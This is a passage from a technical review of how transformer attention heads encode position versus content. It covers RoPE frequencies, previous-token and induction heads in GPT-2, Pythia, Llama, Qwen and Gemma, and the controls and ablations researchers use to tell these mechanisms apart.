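Longer words can further separate the effect of position from the effect of the words themselves. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a head in Pythia 2.8B that attends most strongly from the last token of a four-token word to the first, at offset 3. If the head does the same in shorter words, its peak will be at offset 2 for three-token words and offset 1 for two-token words. Its average profile would then partly depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

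In the first layer of GPT-2, we can calculate the effects of words and positions separately, because the input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* did this for head 7, which joins word pieces. When the query was "iens", the part of the logit that compares the two tokens was highest for "sap" of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, followed by "Al" (as in "Aliens"). The parts that depend on position also favored nearby tokens, regardless of what they were, so both effects contribute to the head's peak. In deeper layers, earlier heads have already mixed words and positions, so researchers have to change the input or the model instead.

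### What each control rules out

**Random tokens** remove grammar and common phrases, so if a peak survives on them, normal word order did not cause it. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* averages a previous-token head's attention over 500 batches of random tokens. If a peak disappears, position may still have played a part, because random tokens also produce unusual queries and keys. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated its entire analysis on random tokens. The models still favoured recent tokens, but in the RoPE models, the effect of limiting some layers to a window of recent tokens became unclear. The paper suggests that random tokens had altered the decay that RoPE produced on natural text.

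Moving the same content to a new position tests whether attention follows it. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved the special token that begins each text from position 0 to position 8. The strongest average attention to position 8 was then 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B, so the attention sink had followed the token, though not completely in Llama, where position 0 still received as much as 0.59 from some head. When a test moves a word by inserting text, the word's attention weight may fall only because more tokens share the attention. Reordering existing text or comparing logits avoids this problem.

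**Replacing a key at the same position** shows how much its content matters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tested a head that attends from a closing bracket's place to the matching opening bracket. The paper replaced the opening bracket's key with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another sequence. Attention to it fell from 0.183 to 0.063, although RoPE's rotation was unchanged. Much of the attention therefore depended on the key's content, but the test does not show what would happen at other offsets.

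This head also has some query and key coordinates that RoPE does not rotate, which allows a second check. The matching bracket received the most attention in 17.6% of cases with all coordinates, 15.3% with only the unrotated ones and 0.04% with only the rotated ones.

We can test whether a head depends on a particular source of position information by altering that source while keeping the words fixed. For example, we can change GPT-2's position vectors or turn off RoPE's rotation. If the profile stays the same, the head may not depend on position, or it may get position information from another source.

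In all these tests, a position can hold information beyond its token. Luger and colleagues studied a text about a trip to Zambia and found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the "a". Moving the "a" to another text would have removed this information.

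### Positional and symbolic behavior

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned these ideas into formal definitions. For a given query, write $\ell(c, p)$ for the logit of a key with content $c$ at position $p$. Let $c_j$ be the content that was originally at position $j$, and let $\pi$ be a reordering of the positions before the query. The head acts *positionally* on this query if putting different content at a position never changes the logit there, so that for every $\pi$ and every earlier position $j$

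$$\ell(c_{\pi(j)},\, j) = \ell(c_j,\, j)$$

It acts *symbolically* if moving the same content to a different position never changes its logit, so that for every $\pi$ and $j$

$$\ell(c_j,\, \pi(j)) = \ell(c_j,\, j)$$

In the table above, "attend to offset 1" is positional, "attend to '1'" is symbolic, and the rule that requires both is neither.

A head that is both positional and symbolic must give every earlier token the same logit. Suppose key A is at one position and key B is at another. Replacing A with B at the first position doesn't change the logit there, because the head is positional. Moving that B to the second position doesn't change its logit either, because the head is symbolic. A and B therefore started with equal logits.

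Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that only come close to the definitions. Let $\lambda$ be the query's logits for all earlier tokens. Let $E_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in a logit when the content at a position changes, and $E_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change when content moves, over all reorderings. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le E_{\text{pos}} + E_{\text{sym}}$$

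If both changes are small, the logits barely vary and the attention is almost even. A head with focused attention can therefore be close to at most one type of behavior, and it may be close to neither. For the rule that requires both "1" and offset 1, the variance, $E_{\text{pos}}$ and $E_{\text{sym}}$ are all 2.25.

A positional head also need not peak at a fixed offset, because the definition involves reordering only the keys, so the offset can still depend on the query. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on sequences where a number determines how many steps to go back. Some heads learned to attend two tokens back from a "2" and four back from a "4". These heads are positional, but their average profile would be spread over several offsets.

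### Measuring the two behaviors

To score real heads, the 2025 study used prompts with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. For each pair of sentences it tested, it took these steps:

1. Measure the average attention from the last token to each of the two sentences.
2. Swap the sentences and measure the attention to the same two places again.
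3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the new pair of averages and the original pair. This gives the positional score.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the new pair and the original pair in reverse order. This gives the symbolic score.
5. Average the scores over the swaps, giving more weight to pairs that originally received very different amounts of attention.

For example, suppose the two places receive attention weights of 0.30 and 0.02 before the swap. If they receive the same weights afterwards, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.13. If they receive 0.02 and 0.30, the scores are reversed. If both receive 0.16, both scores are 0.75, so two fairly high scores do not always mean that attention was even before the swap. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the weights, so the positional score would still be 1 if they dropped to 0.03 and 0.002.

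In Google's Gemma 2 2B, early heads were mostly positional and later heads more symbolic. But symbolic behavior dominated when the sentence containing the answer came first, and positional behavior gradually took over as that sentence moved towards the end. A head's scores therefore apply to a particular prompt, and the study used only one type of prompt for its large models.

### Rotary frequencies in positional and symbolic heads

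Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotary frequency as if it were a separate head. In Gemma 2 2B, low frequencies were mostly symbolic and moderately high ones positional. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which meant their attention was nearly even.

Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, found that heads relying on the highest frequencies attend to the current or previous token. The scoring method may explain the difference, because it averages attention over whole sentences of about six tokens. The fastest RoPE wave repeats every 6.3 tokens, so most of its ups and downs would cancel out. A score based on swapping sentences also can't distinguish offset 1 from offset 2.

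Experiments on small models provide causal evidence that frequency matters. Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a single rotary frequency on two tasks, returning the symbol at a given position and finding the entry with a matching symbol. Accuracy fell on the first task when the frequency was too low and on the second when it was too high. They also proved that a simple one-layer model cannot find the most recent of several matching symbols with a purely positional or purely symbolic head. Two frequencies are enough for this task, and one of them can be zero.

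*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) points out that even a single frequency can mix position and content, because the phase of each wave depends on the content of the two tokens. At a frequency of 0.1 radians per token, a phase shift of 0.5 radians moves the wave's peak by 5 tokens, so changing a word can change the offset at which a head attends most strongly.

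*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used model weights to measure how much each head relies on these phases. This measure correlated with attention to the previous token in two Pythia models and a Llama model (0.42 to 0.53). As a check, the paper repeated the calculation for GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which do not use RoPE, and found no significant correlation. Previous-token heads in those models must use another mechanism to attend to the previous token.

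### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

Informal experiments from 2023 suggest that previous-token heads in GPT-2 small do not simply match each position with the one before it. They could do so, because the model has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions.

The experiments first averaged each head's attention along every diagonal. In 69 of the 144 heads, the highest average was at offset 1. A stricter test divides the second-highest average by the highest, and a lower ratio indicates a clearer previous-token head. The ratio was 0.01 for head 11 in layer 4, the previous-token head that Vig and Belinkov also found. It was 0.18 for the next head and 0.33 for both head 2 in layer 2 and head 3 in layer 3.

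The next step replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of ten neighboring positions. All ten positions in a group had identical vectors, so the vectors no longer showed which of two tokens in a group came first. But the heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 attended to the previous token almost exactly as before, and the model could still repeat "apple orange" in the right order.

The causal mask also provides position information, which heads in the first layers can use to write information about order into the residual stream. To test this, another experiment kept the original position vectors but stopped every fifth token from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the layer 4 head's pattern, which had persisted when the position vectors were changed.

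Giving the model a text that repeats one token 1,024 times isolates the position information in later layers, because any differences between positions in the residual stream must then come from position. Averaging this information over groups of ten positions just before layer 2 badly disrupted head 2 in that layer. The same change just before layer 4 had little effect on head 11 in that layer, so head 11 must use other information.

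The logits suggest how the two kinds of head work. Both the original position vectors and the later position information form a helix, a shape that *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes for the original vectors. A query that points along the curve gives higher logits to later positions nearby. The head in layer 2 seems to use this, together with the mask and a penalty on tokens that match the query:

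| Offset | Logit from position | Penalty for matching the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

(These numbers are invented.) The mask removes all later tokens and the penalty lowers the current token's logit, so the previous token has the highest logit. But if the previous token is the same word as the current one, the penalty also lowers its logit by 6, and the head attends to offset 2 instead. Repeated words disrupt these heads, which supports this explanation.

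Head 11 in layer 4 has a distinct peak at offset 1 even in its logits. It seems to combine signals from at least six of the earlier, less precise previous-token heads. It also performs worse when a word appears twice in a row, although its attention hardly varies between texts.

Most of this evidence comes from attention patterns on individual texts, with no measure of how much they changed across many texts. More recent work supports the idea that early heads write position information into the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that a linear model could recover a token's absolute position from the output of a group of early heads with an $R^2$ of about 0.67. Some of these heads attend mostly to the start of the text. They always copy the same vector from there, but how much attention they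 give it changes with position.

In GPT-2, a head's classification can also depend on whether we move key vectors or swap words in the text. Position enters GPT-2 only through the residual stream, so moving a complete key vector never changes its logit. Every head is therefore symbolic under Urrutia and colleagues' formal definition, including the previous-token heads. If we swap words instead, the model recalculates the position information, and head 11 in layer 4 looks almost purely positional.

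### Absolute position in RoPE models

So far, a positional effect in a RoPE model has meant a dependence on the offset. Attention in these models also depends on the absolute positions of the query and key. Even if a head's logits depend only on the offset, its weights still depend on the query's position, because the softmax denominator gains a term with every token.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position adds to a description based on offset alone. They fitted each head's logits with a separate value for every offset, then added the query's and key's positions and recorded the increase in explained variance:

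$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset and positions}} - R^2_{\text{offset}}$$

The separate values are important because RoPE produces waves. If the baseline were a straight line, ordinary waves would look like an effect of absolute position in this test.

On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the average increase was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. In one Mistral head, the increase reached 24 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so it did not depend on meaningful content.

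The effect was much stronger near the start of the text:

| Query position | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Removing the causal mask reduced the average effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the softmax denominator and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This division is less clear than it appears, because they define $\Delta R^2$ for logits, and a head's softmax denominator changes only its weights. Removing the mask can still affect logits by changing the vectors that earlier layers produce. The models were also trained with a mask, so removing it may change other things.

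The first token is an easier source to identify in the residual stream. It can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, its vectors are identical in every text and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. With the mask removed, replacing this token's initial vector in Llama-3.2-3B reduced the remaining effect on the first five queries by 40%.

Turning off RoPE's rotation made the effect of absolute position on the logits two to three times larger, because the rotation had partly hidden the position information in the residual stream. A profile that survives without RoPE can therefore still come from position.

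For most heads, leaving out the first 25 or so queries removes much of this effect. To find the exceptions, we can calculate one logit profile from queries in the middle of the text and another from queries near the end, using the same range of offsets. If the profiles also differ on random tokens, absolute position is a likely cause.

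## What does a peak at one offset indicate?

A sharp peak at one offset suggests that a head looks tokens up by relative position. On this hypothesis, a head with a peak at offset 2 attends to a token because it is two places back, whatever the token is. But words can cause a peak too, as with the head that links "776" to "1". To accept the hypothesis, we would want to see four things:

- The peak survives on random tokens.
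- It stays at the same offset in longer texts.
- The words have little influence on the logit. In a RoPE model, this means that the head's queries are nearly identical before rotation, and so are its keys.
- Removing the position signal that supposedly causes the peak also removes the peak.

### Fixed-offset heads in three models

Cheng and colleagues looked for such heads in three models that use RoPE: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 784 heads. The table shows how many of them are on the researchers' lists of slash-dominant heads (average weight of at least 0.1), and the average weight of the strongest head at each offset.

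| Offset | Heads | Strongest head, natural text | Same head, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 86 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

One head can appear at several offsets. Of the 43 heads at offset 2, 32 are also on the list for offset 1.

One head in Gemma-7B had an average attention weight at offset 1 of 0.33 on natural text and 0.75 on random tokens, so something in natural text must draw attention away from the previous token. Position determines where this head's peak is, but the words affect its height.

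For distant offsets, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001 and searched only offsets from 500 to 5,000. At that threshold, almost every head would qualify at offsets below 10. They skipped offsets 5 to 499 because they expected related words to have too much influence there. They found distant peaks in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 but none in Gemma. Three example peaks from Qwen2.5, at offsets 804, 937 and 1,934, also remained when the input was random tokens.

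The lower threshold is about five times the weight each token would get if a head spread its attention evenly over 5,000 tokens. But at offset 500, a head that always spread its attention evenly would average about 0.00045, and the threshold is only about twice that.

### How much do the words matter?

To measure how similar a head's queries are before rotation, Cheng and colleagues put them into a matrix with one row per token and calculated the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$ The share belonging to the largest is

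$$r_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

This share is 1 if every query is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. In each model, the average share among slash-dominant heads at offsets 0 to 4 was above 0.9 for the queries or the keys. It was lower among heads in general. The vectors also had similar lengths, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that content does little to distinguish one token from another in these heads. However, often only the queries or only the keys are nearly constant. In head 15 of layer 21 in Qwen2.5, the strongest previous-token head in the table above, the share is 0.96 for queries but only 0.71 for keys, and it takes 33 directions to account for 95% of the keys' squared length. Even a constant query can match some of these keys better than others.

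The residual stream vectors entering this head vary much more, with a share of 0.24, so the head's own weights must remove most of the differences. Cheng and colleagues traced how this happens in the first layer. Qwen2.5 adds a fixed bias vector to every query and key, and this bias outweighs the part that varies between tokens. Gemma and Llama3 have no such bias, but their token vectors cluster around a common direction, forming a cone, and the query and key matrices pick out that direction.

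*TriAttention* found tightly clustered vectors in most heads of Qwen3-8B. Such vectors are compatible with any curve that a sum of waves can produce, so nearly constant vectors are not enough to identify a fixed-offset head.

### Fast waves make the peak and slow waves suppress repeats

Cheng and colleagues also tested which rotary frequencies the peaks depend on. They divided the frequencies into fast, medium and slow groups, left a sample of dimension pairs from one group unrotated (six of the 64 pairs in Qwen2.5), and recalculated the attention weights. The table shows the average weight at offset 1 for one previous-token head in each model.

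| Head | All pairs rotated | Some fast pairs unrotated | Some medium pairs unrotated | Some slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, layer 14, head 26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 21, head 15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

The paper credits both fast and medium frequencies, but these three heads depend almost entirely on the fast ones. A few heads in Gemma do not fit the pattern. For example, the value for head 13 in layer 19 fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever frequency group had its rotation removed, so we can learn little from the test about how that head works.

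Slow pairs can still affect the dot product at offsets further from the peak. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied Phi-1, a small Microsoft model with only 16 rotary pairs per head. He replaced each head's queries and keys with their means and plotted each pair's contribution to the dot product at each offset. In a head that attends mainly to offsets 0, 1 and 2, the pair with the longest vectors rotates slowly, by about 0.001 radians per token. Its contribution was about −35 at offset 0 and more negative at every other offset in the model's 2,048-token context.

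Removing this pair's wave hardly changed the shape of the curve over the first 50 tokens. The wave is almost flat there, so removing it lowers all the logits by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. At longer distances, the other waves came back into phase at certain offsets, and the total rose close to its starting value. Without the slow wave, the head would have attended to tokens at those distances.

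Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its wave stays below its starting value throughout the context. In the notation of the cosine formula, with a context of $N$ tokens, this requires

$$\theta_f < \frac{2\pi}{N}, \qquad 0 < \phi_f < \pi - \frac{\theta_f N}{2}$$

The first condition prevents the wave from completing a full cycle. The second means the wave starts out falling and does not return to its starting height before the context ends.

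These conditions predict where unusually long key vectors occur. Jonasson counted the pairs whose mean key vector was longer than 6. In Phi-1, 97% of these pairs had frequencies low enough to meet the first condition, compared with only 31% of all pairs. The corresponding figures were 95% and 28% in Llama-2-7B, and 92% and 28% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The phase condition held for 66% to 88% of the long vectors, and many of the rest missed it by less than 0.1 radians.

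Phi-1 also has heads that use the fastest pair, which rotates by 1 radian per token. In the heads where this pair has the longest vectors, the mean query and mean key are about 1 radian apart, so the wave peaks at offset 1. Barbero and colleagues constructed this same arrangement by hand.

The slow waves in Phi-1 are compatible with the small effect of slow pairs in Cheng and colleagues' test. The researchers left most of the slow pairs rotating, and those may have been enough to suppress the repeats.

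### Which encodings can select an offset greater than 1?

We do not know what a head in a trained language model is supposed to look up. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem with their small copying model, in which the correct answer is always the token at offset $K$. The tokens are random, so only position can identify the right one.

They trained versions with RoPE, ALiBi and a T5-style bias on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. The ALiBi version copied the previous token with about 97% accuracy at all lengths up to 48. But when the task was to copy the token two positions back ($K = 2$), its accuracy was 11% to 13%, with 5% expected by chance, and the head attended to offset 1 instead. The ALiBi penalty always favors offset 1 over offset 2, and because the words are random, the head can't use their content to compensate.

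The other two encodings learned both offsets. RoPE stayed at 100% for $K = 2$ at 48 tokens, while the T5 version fell from 100% to 44%. As the text gets longer, more tokens share a T5 bucket and compete with the target. Learned absolute positions failed beyond the training lengths for $K = 2$ and $K = 3$, as they had for $K = 1$.

A model with two layers of four heads gave similar results for $K = 3$. With RoPE, it was fully accurate at 48 tokens, and the copying head's profile was the same at 16 and 48 tokens. With absolute positions, accuracy dropped to 37% at 48 tokens, and the head's peak spread out.

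Singh and colleagues then examined how the RoPE heads had learned their offsets. They proved that the average logit reaches its highest possible value at offset $K$ only if the mean query and mean key align exactly at that offset in every contributing rotary pair. Trained heads came close to this alignment. With the key rotated to the target offset, the cosine similarity between the mean query and mean key was 0.83 for $K = 2$ and 0.87 for $K = 3$, compared with 0.07 and −0.40 without the rotation. For $K$ from 2 to 5, the curve predicted from the mean vectors peaked at offset $K$.

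For $K = 1$, however, the predicted curve peaked at offset 0. The head had learned to give more weight to nearer tokens and to use content to reduce the weight on its own token, which left the previous token with the highest weight. Some previous-token heads in GPT-2 small seem to use a similar method. This solution also worked less well in longer sequences, with 83% accuracy at 48 tokens.

A peak at offset 1 is weaker evidence of an exact lookup than a peak at offset 2 or 3, because a bias toward nearby tokens can also produce a peak at 1 if something rules out the current token. To tell the two explanations apart, we can check whether the positional kernel itself peaks at 1 or at 0.

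A perfect peak at training lengths can also be misleading. When Singh and colleagues removed the softmax and used the raw logits as weights, the RoPE model was 96% accurate at a trained length but 7% at 48 tokens. Many sums of waves agree at the offsets seen in training and differ beyond them. With the softmax, training produced a sum that still worked at longer lengths.

### One kind of peak, several mechanisms

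Previous-token heads in different models can have similar profiles and very different weights. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* compared seven models using the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of each head's combined query-key matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$. If this matrix is symmetric, swapping the query and key vectors leaves the logit unchanged (before any rotation) and all the eigenvalues are real. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues. The paper measures the imaginary share:

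$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

It then takes the five strongest previous-token heads in each model and ranks their values of $D$ among those of all the model's heads.

| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
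| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all coordinates | 79 |

The two groups do not overlap. The paper's explanation is that with absolute positions, a head can symmetrically match each position vector with similar vectors nearby, and the causal mask removes the later tokens. ALiBi adds the preference for nearby tokens outside the query-key matrix. With RoPE, the head has to encode the offset in the angles between its queries and keys.

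With only seven models, a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.029, the smallest this comparison can produce. Only one of the models uses ALiBi, and only one uses RoPE on all coordinates. These heads' values are typically close to the 0.61 expected of random matrices, while most other heads in the RoPE models have fallen to around 0.40 to 0.45, so a high percentile does not mean that training added rotation to these heads.

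### The previous-token head in an induction circuit

Previous-token heads matter partly because induction heads depend on them. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. The model can predict "Curie" in three steps:

1. At "Curie", a previous-token head attends to "Marie" and adds information about it to the residual stream. The vector at "Curie" now also records which token came before.
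2. At the second "Marie", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Marie". It attends to "Curie".
3. The induction head copies information about "Curie" to the current position, which makes "Curie" more likely as the next token.

Only the first step uses a fixed offset. If the early head attended to offset 2 instead of 1, it would store the record of "Marie" one token too late, and the induction head would attend to the word after "Curie".

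*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* checked this connection by measuring how much each earlier head's output overlaps with what an induction head's query-key matrix reads. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, the clearest previous-token head, ranked first among all earlier heads (60 or 72, depending on the induction head's layer) for each of three induction heads. In Pythia-410m, head 2 in layer 5 ranked first for each of three induction heads.

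An ablation then tested whether the model needs the rotary phase in such heads. Each wave in the cosine formula has two parts:

$$A_f\cos(\theta_f\Delta+\phi_f) = A_f\cos\phi_f\cos(\theta_f\Delta) - A_f\sin\phi_f\sin(\theta_f\Delta)$$

The ablation removes the sine part. The remaining curve has the same value at offsets Δ and −Δ, so the head's positional kernel no longer distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. In Pythia-410m, the ablation flattened the peak at offset 1.

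The paper applied this ablation to every head in three RoPE models, one at a time, and measured the prediction loss on repeated random sequences. These heads had the largest effects:

| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Layer 5, head 2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Layer 1, head 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 14, head 26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

All three heads were among the top two in their model for attention to the previous token. The Llama head is in the same place in the network as the head Cheng and colleagues tested in the instruction-tuned version. In their test, leaving some fast pairs unrotated cut that head's weight at offset 1 from 0.516 to 0.077. Together, the two experiments connect the fast rotations to the peak and the rotary phase to the model's ability to continue repeated text.

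But most heads with a peak at offset 1 had no such effect. In all three models, at least 92% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, including other heads that gave the previous token more than half of their attention. The paper suggests that several heads may provide the same information, so removing one makes little difference. It also says that Llama's strongest previous-token head has no effect because layer 0 is too early to supply induction heads. This explanation is less convincing, since in two-layer models the previous-token head is always in the first layer. A peak at offset 1 shows that a head could supply an induction circuit, but an ablation is needed to determine whether it does.

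### Does training have to produce this mechanism?

Cheng and colleagues proved that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head under conditions like those they observed. Their model has two attention layers with one head each. Its input is a list of examples $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ followed by a new $x$, and it must predict the matching $y$. Each $y$ is the dot product of $x$ with a hidden vector that differs between prompts. Since each $x$ comes from a small set of vectors, the model can find an earlier example with the same $x$ and copy its $y$, much as an induction circuit does.

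The proof relies on two main assumptions. First, all token vectors share a common component, as on the cone in Gemma and Llama3. Second, the $n$ rotary frequencies that act on this component add up to something close to a pulse:

$$\Big|\sum_{s=1}^{n} \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\delta_0(x) - C_2\Big| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta_0(x)$ is 1 when $x = 0$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum has a spike of height $C_1$ above a constant background $C_2$. The error $\epsilon$ must shrink in proportion to $C_1/N$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens. If training shifts the phases so that the spike falls at offset 1, increasing the norm of the query vectors can then concentrate attention at that offset.

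Under these assumptions, the first layer learns to give the previous token a weight of at least $1-\epsilon_1$, where $\epsilon_1$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$. In a second stage of training, the other layer learns to attend to examples with the matching $x$, and the prediction error becomes small. The same argument works for another offset if each $y$ in the data is that far from its $x$.

The theorem assumes most of the structure that training would otherwise have to learn. The first layer's queries and keys can read only the shared component, so that layer cannot attend by content. The second layer's keys are fixed to read the first layer's output, and gradient descent adjusts only part of the query matrices. The result shows that these conditions are sufficient for learning a previous-token head in a simplified model, but not that language models learn theirs this way.

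The pulse condition also fits standard RoPE only loosely. Standard frequencies never exceed 1 radian per token, and $\cos(1)$ is 0.54, so every wave has at least 54% of its height one token from the peak. An equal-weight sum of these waves therefore cannot drop to a low background in one step, although Cheng and colleagues found a shape similar to a pulse when they added up the frequencies that contribute most in the three language models.

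*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tracked how real previous-token heads developed across 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. In both models, the head that would become the main previous-token head gave the previous token 37% of its attention at step 512 and 95% at step 1,000. Over the same interval, it rose from the bottom 4% of heads to the top 10% in reliance on the rotary phase. In most other heads, $D$ fell only later. Before the main previous-token head formed, it could not be reliably identified from its weights.

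The paper also trained two-layer models that had to learn induction while a penalty blocked one of the usual mechanisms. Every model succeeded, but more slowly:

- With absolute positions, the unconstrained models took 600 steps. Forcing the query-key matrix to be symmetric raised this to 1,740.
- With RoPE, the unconstrained models took about 940 steps. Forcing the same matrix to be symmetric took about 1.7 times as long, and the positional kernel looked the same as before, because the head could still use the rotary phase.
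- Suppressing the rotary phase in RoPE models took about 1.4 times as long. These models formed a different kernel, which still peaked at offset 1.

A kernel without sine terms can peak at offset 1 if some of its cosines have negative amplitudes. For example, $3\cos(0.5\Delta) - \cos(\Delta)$ is 2.00 at offset 0, 2.09 at offset 1, 2.04 at offset 2 and 1.20 at offset 3. This kernel has an equal peak at offset −1, but the causal mask removes that peak.

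Removing the phase from a trained head can badly damage induction even though a model trained without it would have found another solution. The ablation shows how the existing head works, but other heads with the same profile may work differently.

### Wide peaks and side peaks

A wide peak is weaker evidence for exact lookup because a general preference for recent tokens can produce it. In Gemma-7B, head 1 in layer 0 is slash-dominant at offsets 1, 2, 3 and 4, with average weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at offsets 2, 3 and 4. It appears on Cheng and colleagues' lists as four fixed-offset patterns, but "attends to the last few tokens" describes it better. Such a head would also provide poor input to an induction circuit, because each position would record a mixture of the preceding tokens and the induction head could match the wrong one.

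The peak's width can also depend on how many frequencies a head has. When Singh and colleagues split the same total width among four heads instead of one, each head had fewer rotary pairs, and the peak weight for $K = 2$ at 48 tokens fell from 0.69 to 0.30. So two heads can perform the same lookup with different precision.

A head with a peak at a distant offset may attend much more to a nearby one. The three examples of distant peaks in Qwen2.5, at offsets 804, 937 and 1,934, all come from heads that are also on the list for offset 1. These heads give the previous token an average weight of at least 0.1 and the distant token a weight of around 0.001. The distant peaks may be offsets where the waves that produce the peak at offset 1 nearly line up again. The peaks persist on random tokens, which is consistent with this explanation because such repeats would not depend on the words.

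Many distant peaks are also broad or belong to a head with many others. Head 9 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 passes the threshold at every offset from 912 to 930. Head 15 in the same layer passes it at 51 offsets between 917 and 3,695. There is no obvious reason for a model to look up tokens at exactly those offsets, and Cheng and colleagues do not identify a use for them. One could test whether a distant peak has a function by suppressing attention at its offsets alone and measuring the change in the model's predictions.

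Two peaks of similar height may instead come from different queries. Singh and colleagues trained a single head to read offset 1 or offset 3 depending on the last token, and it was fully accurate at the lengths it was trained on. A separate profile for each type of query token would show the two lookups.

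## What does a steady fall or rise with distance indicate?

At least three kinds of head can produce a falling profile, even after correction for dilution and attention sinks. A head may have a built-in bias toward recent tokens, so that it attends to the nearest of several good matches. It may summarize local context, averaging information from the last few dozen tokens almost regardless of what they are. Or it may attend purely by content, and its attention falls with distance only because related words tend to be close together.

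Two of the controls described earlier, moving a token further back and replacing it at the same offset, can separate these explanations if we compare logits.

| Type of head | Same token, further back | Different token, same offset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for recent tokens | Logit falls | Logit changes |
| Summary of local context | Logit falls | Logit barely changes |
| Content search | Logit stays the same | Logit changes |

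The difference between the first two rows is one of degree, since few heads ignore content completely.

### Tests on running models

*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of distance by inserting neutral filler between a key step in a model's reasoning and the final answer. As the filler increased the distance by up to 40%, attention from the answer to the key step fell steadily. The paper attributes this mainly to distance, but the filler also dilutes attention. For example, if a head gave every token the same logit and nearly all of the context lay between the two points, 40% more tokens would cut each token's weight by 29%. Placing the same filler before the key step would be a useful control, because it adds the same number of tokens without changing the distance.

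Another option is to scramble the words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributes to the next-word prediction at each layer of four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. The researchers moved a 10-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word appeared once at every position. The profiles favored recent positions, and the correlation between profiles from scrambled and natural text was above 0.99. Normal word order therefore can't be the main cause of the overall shape.

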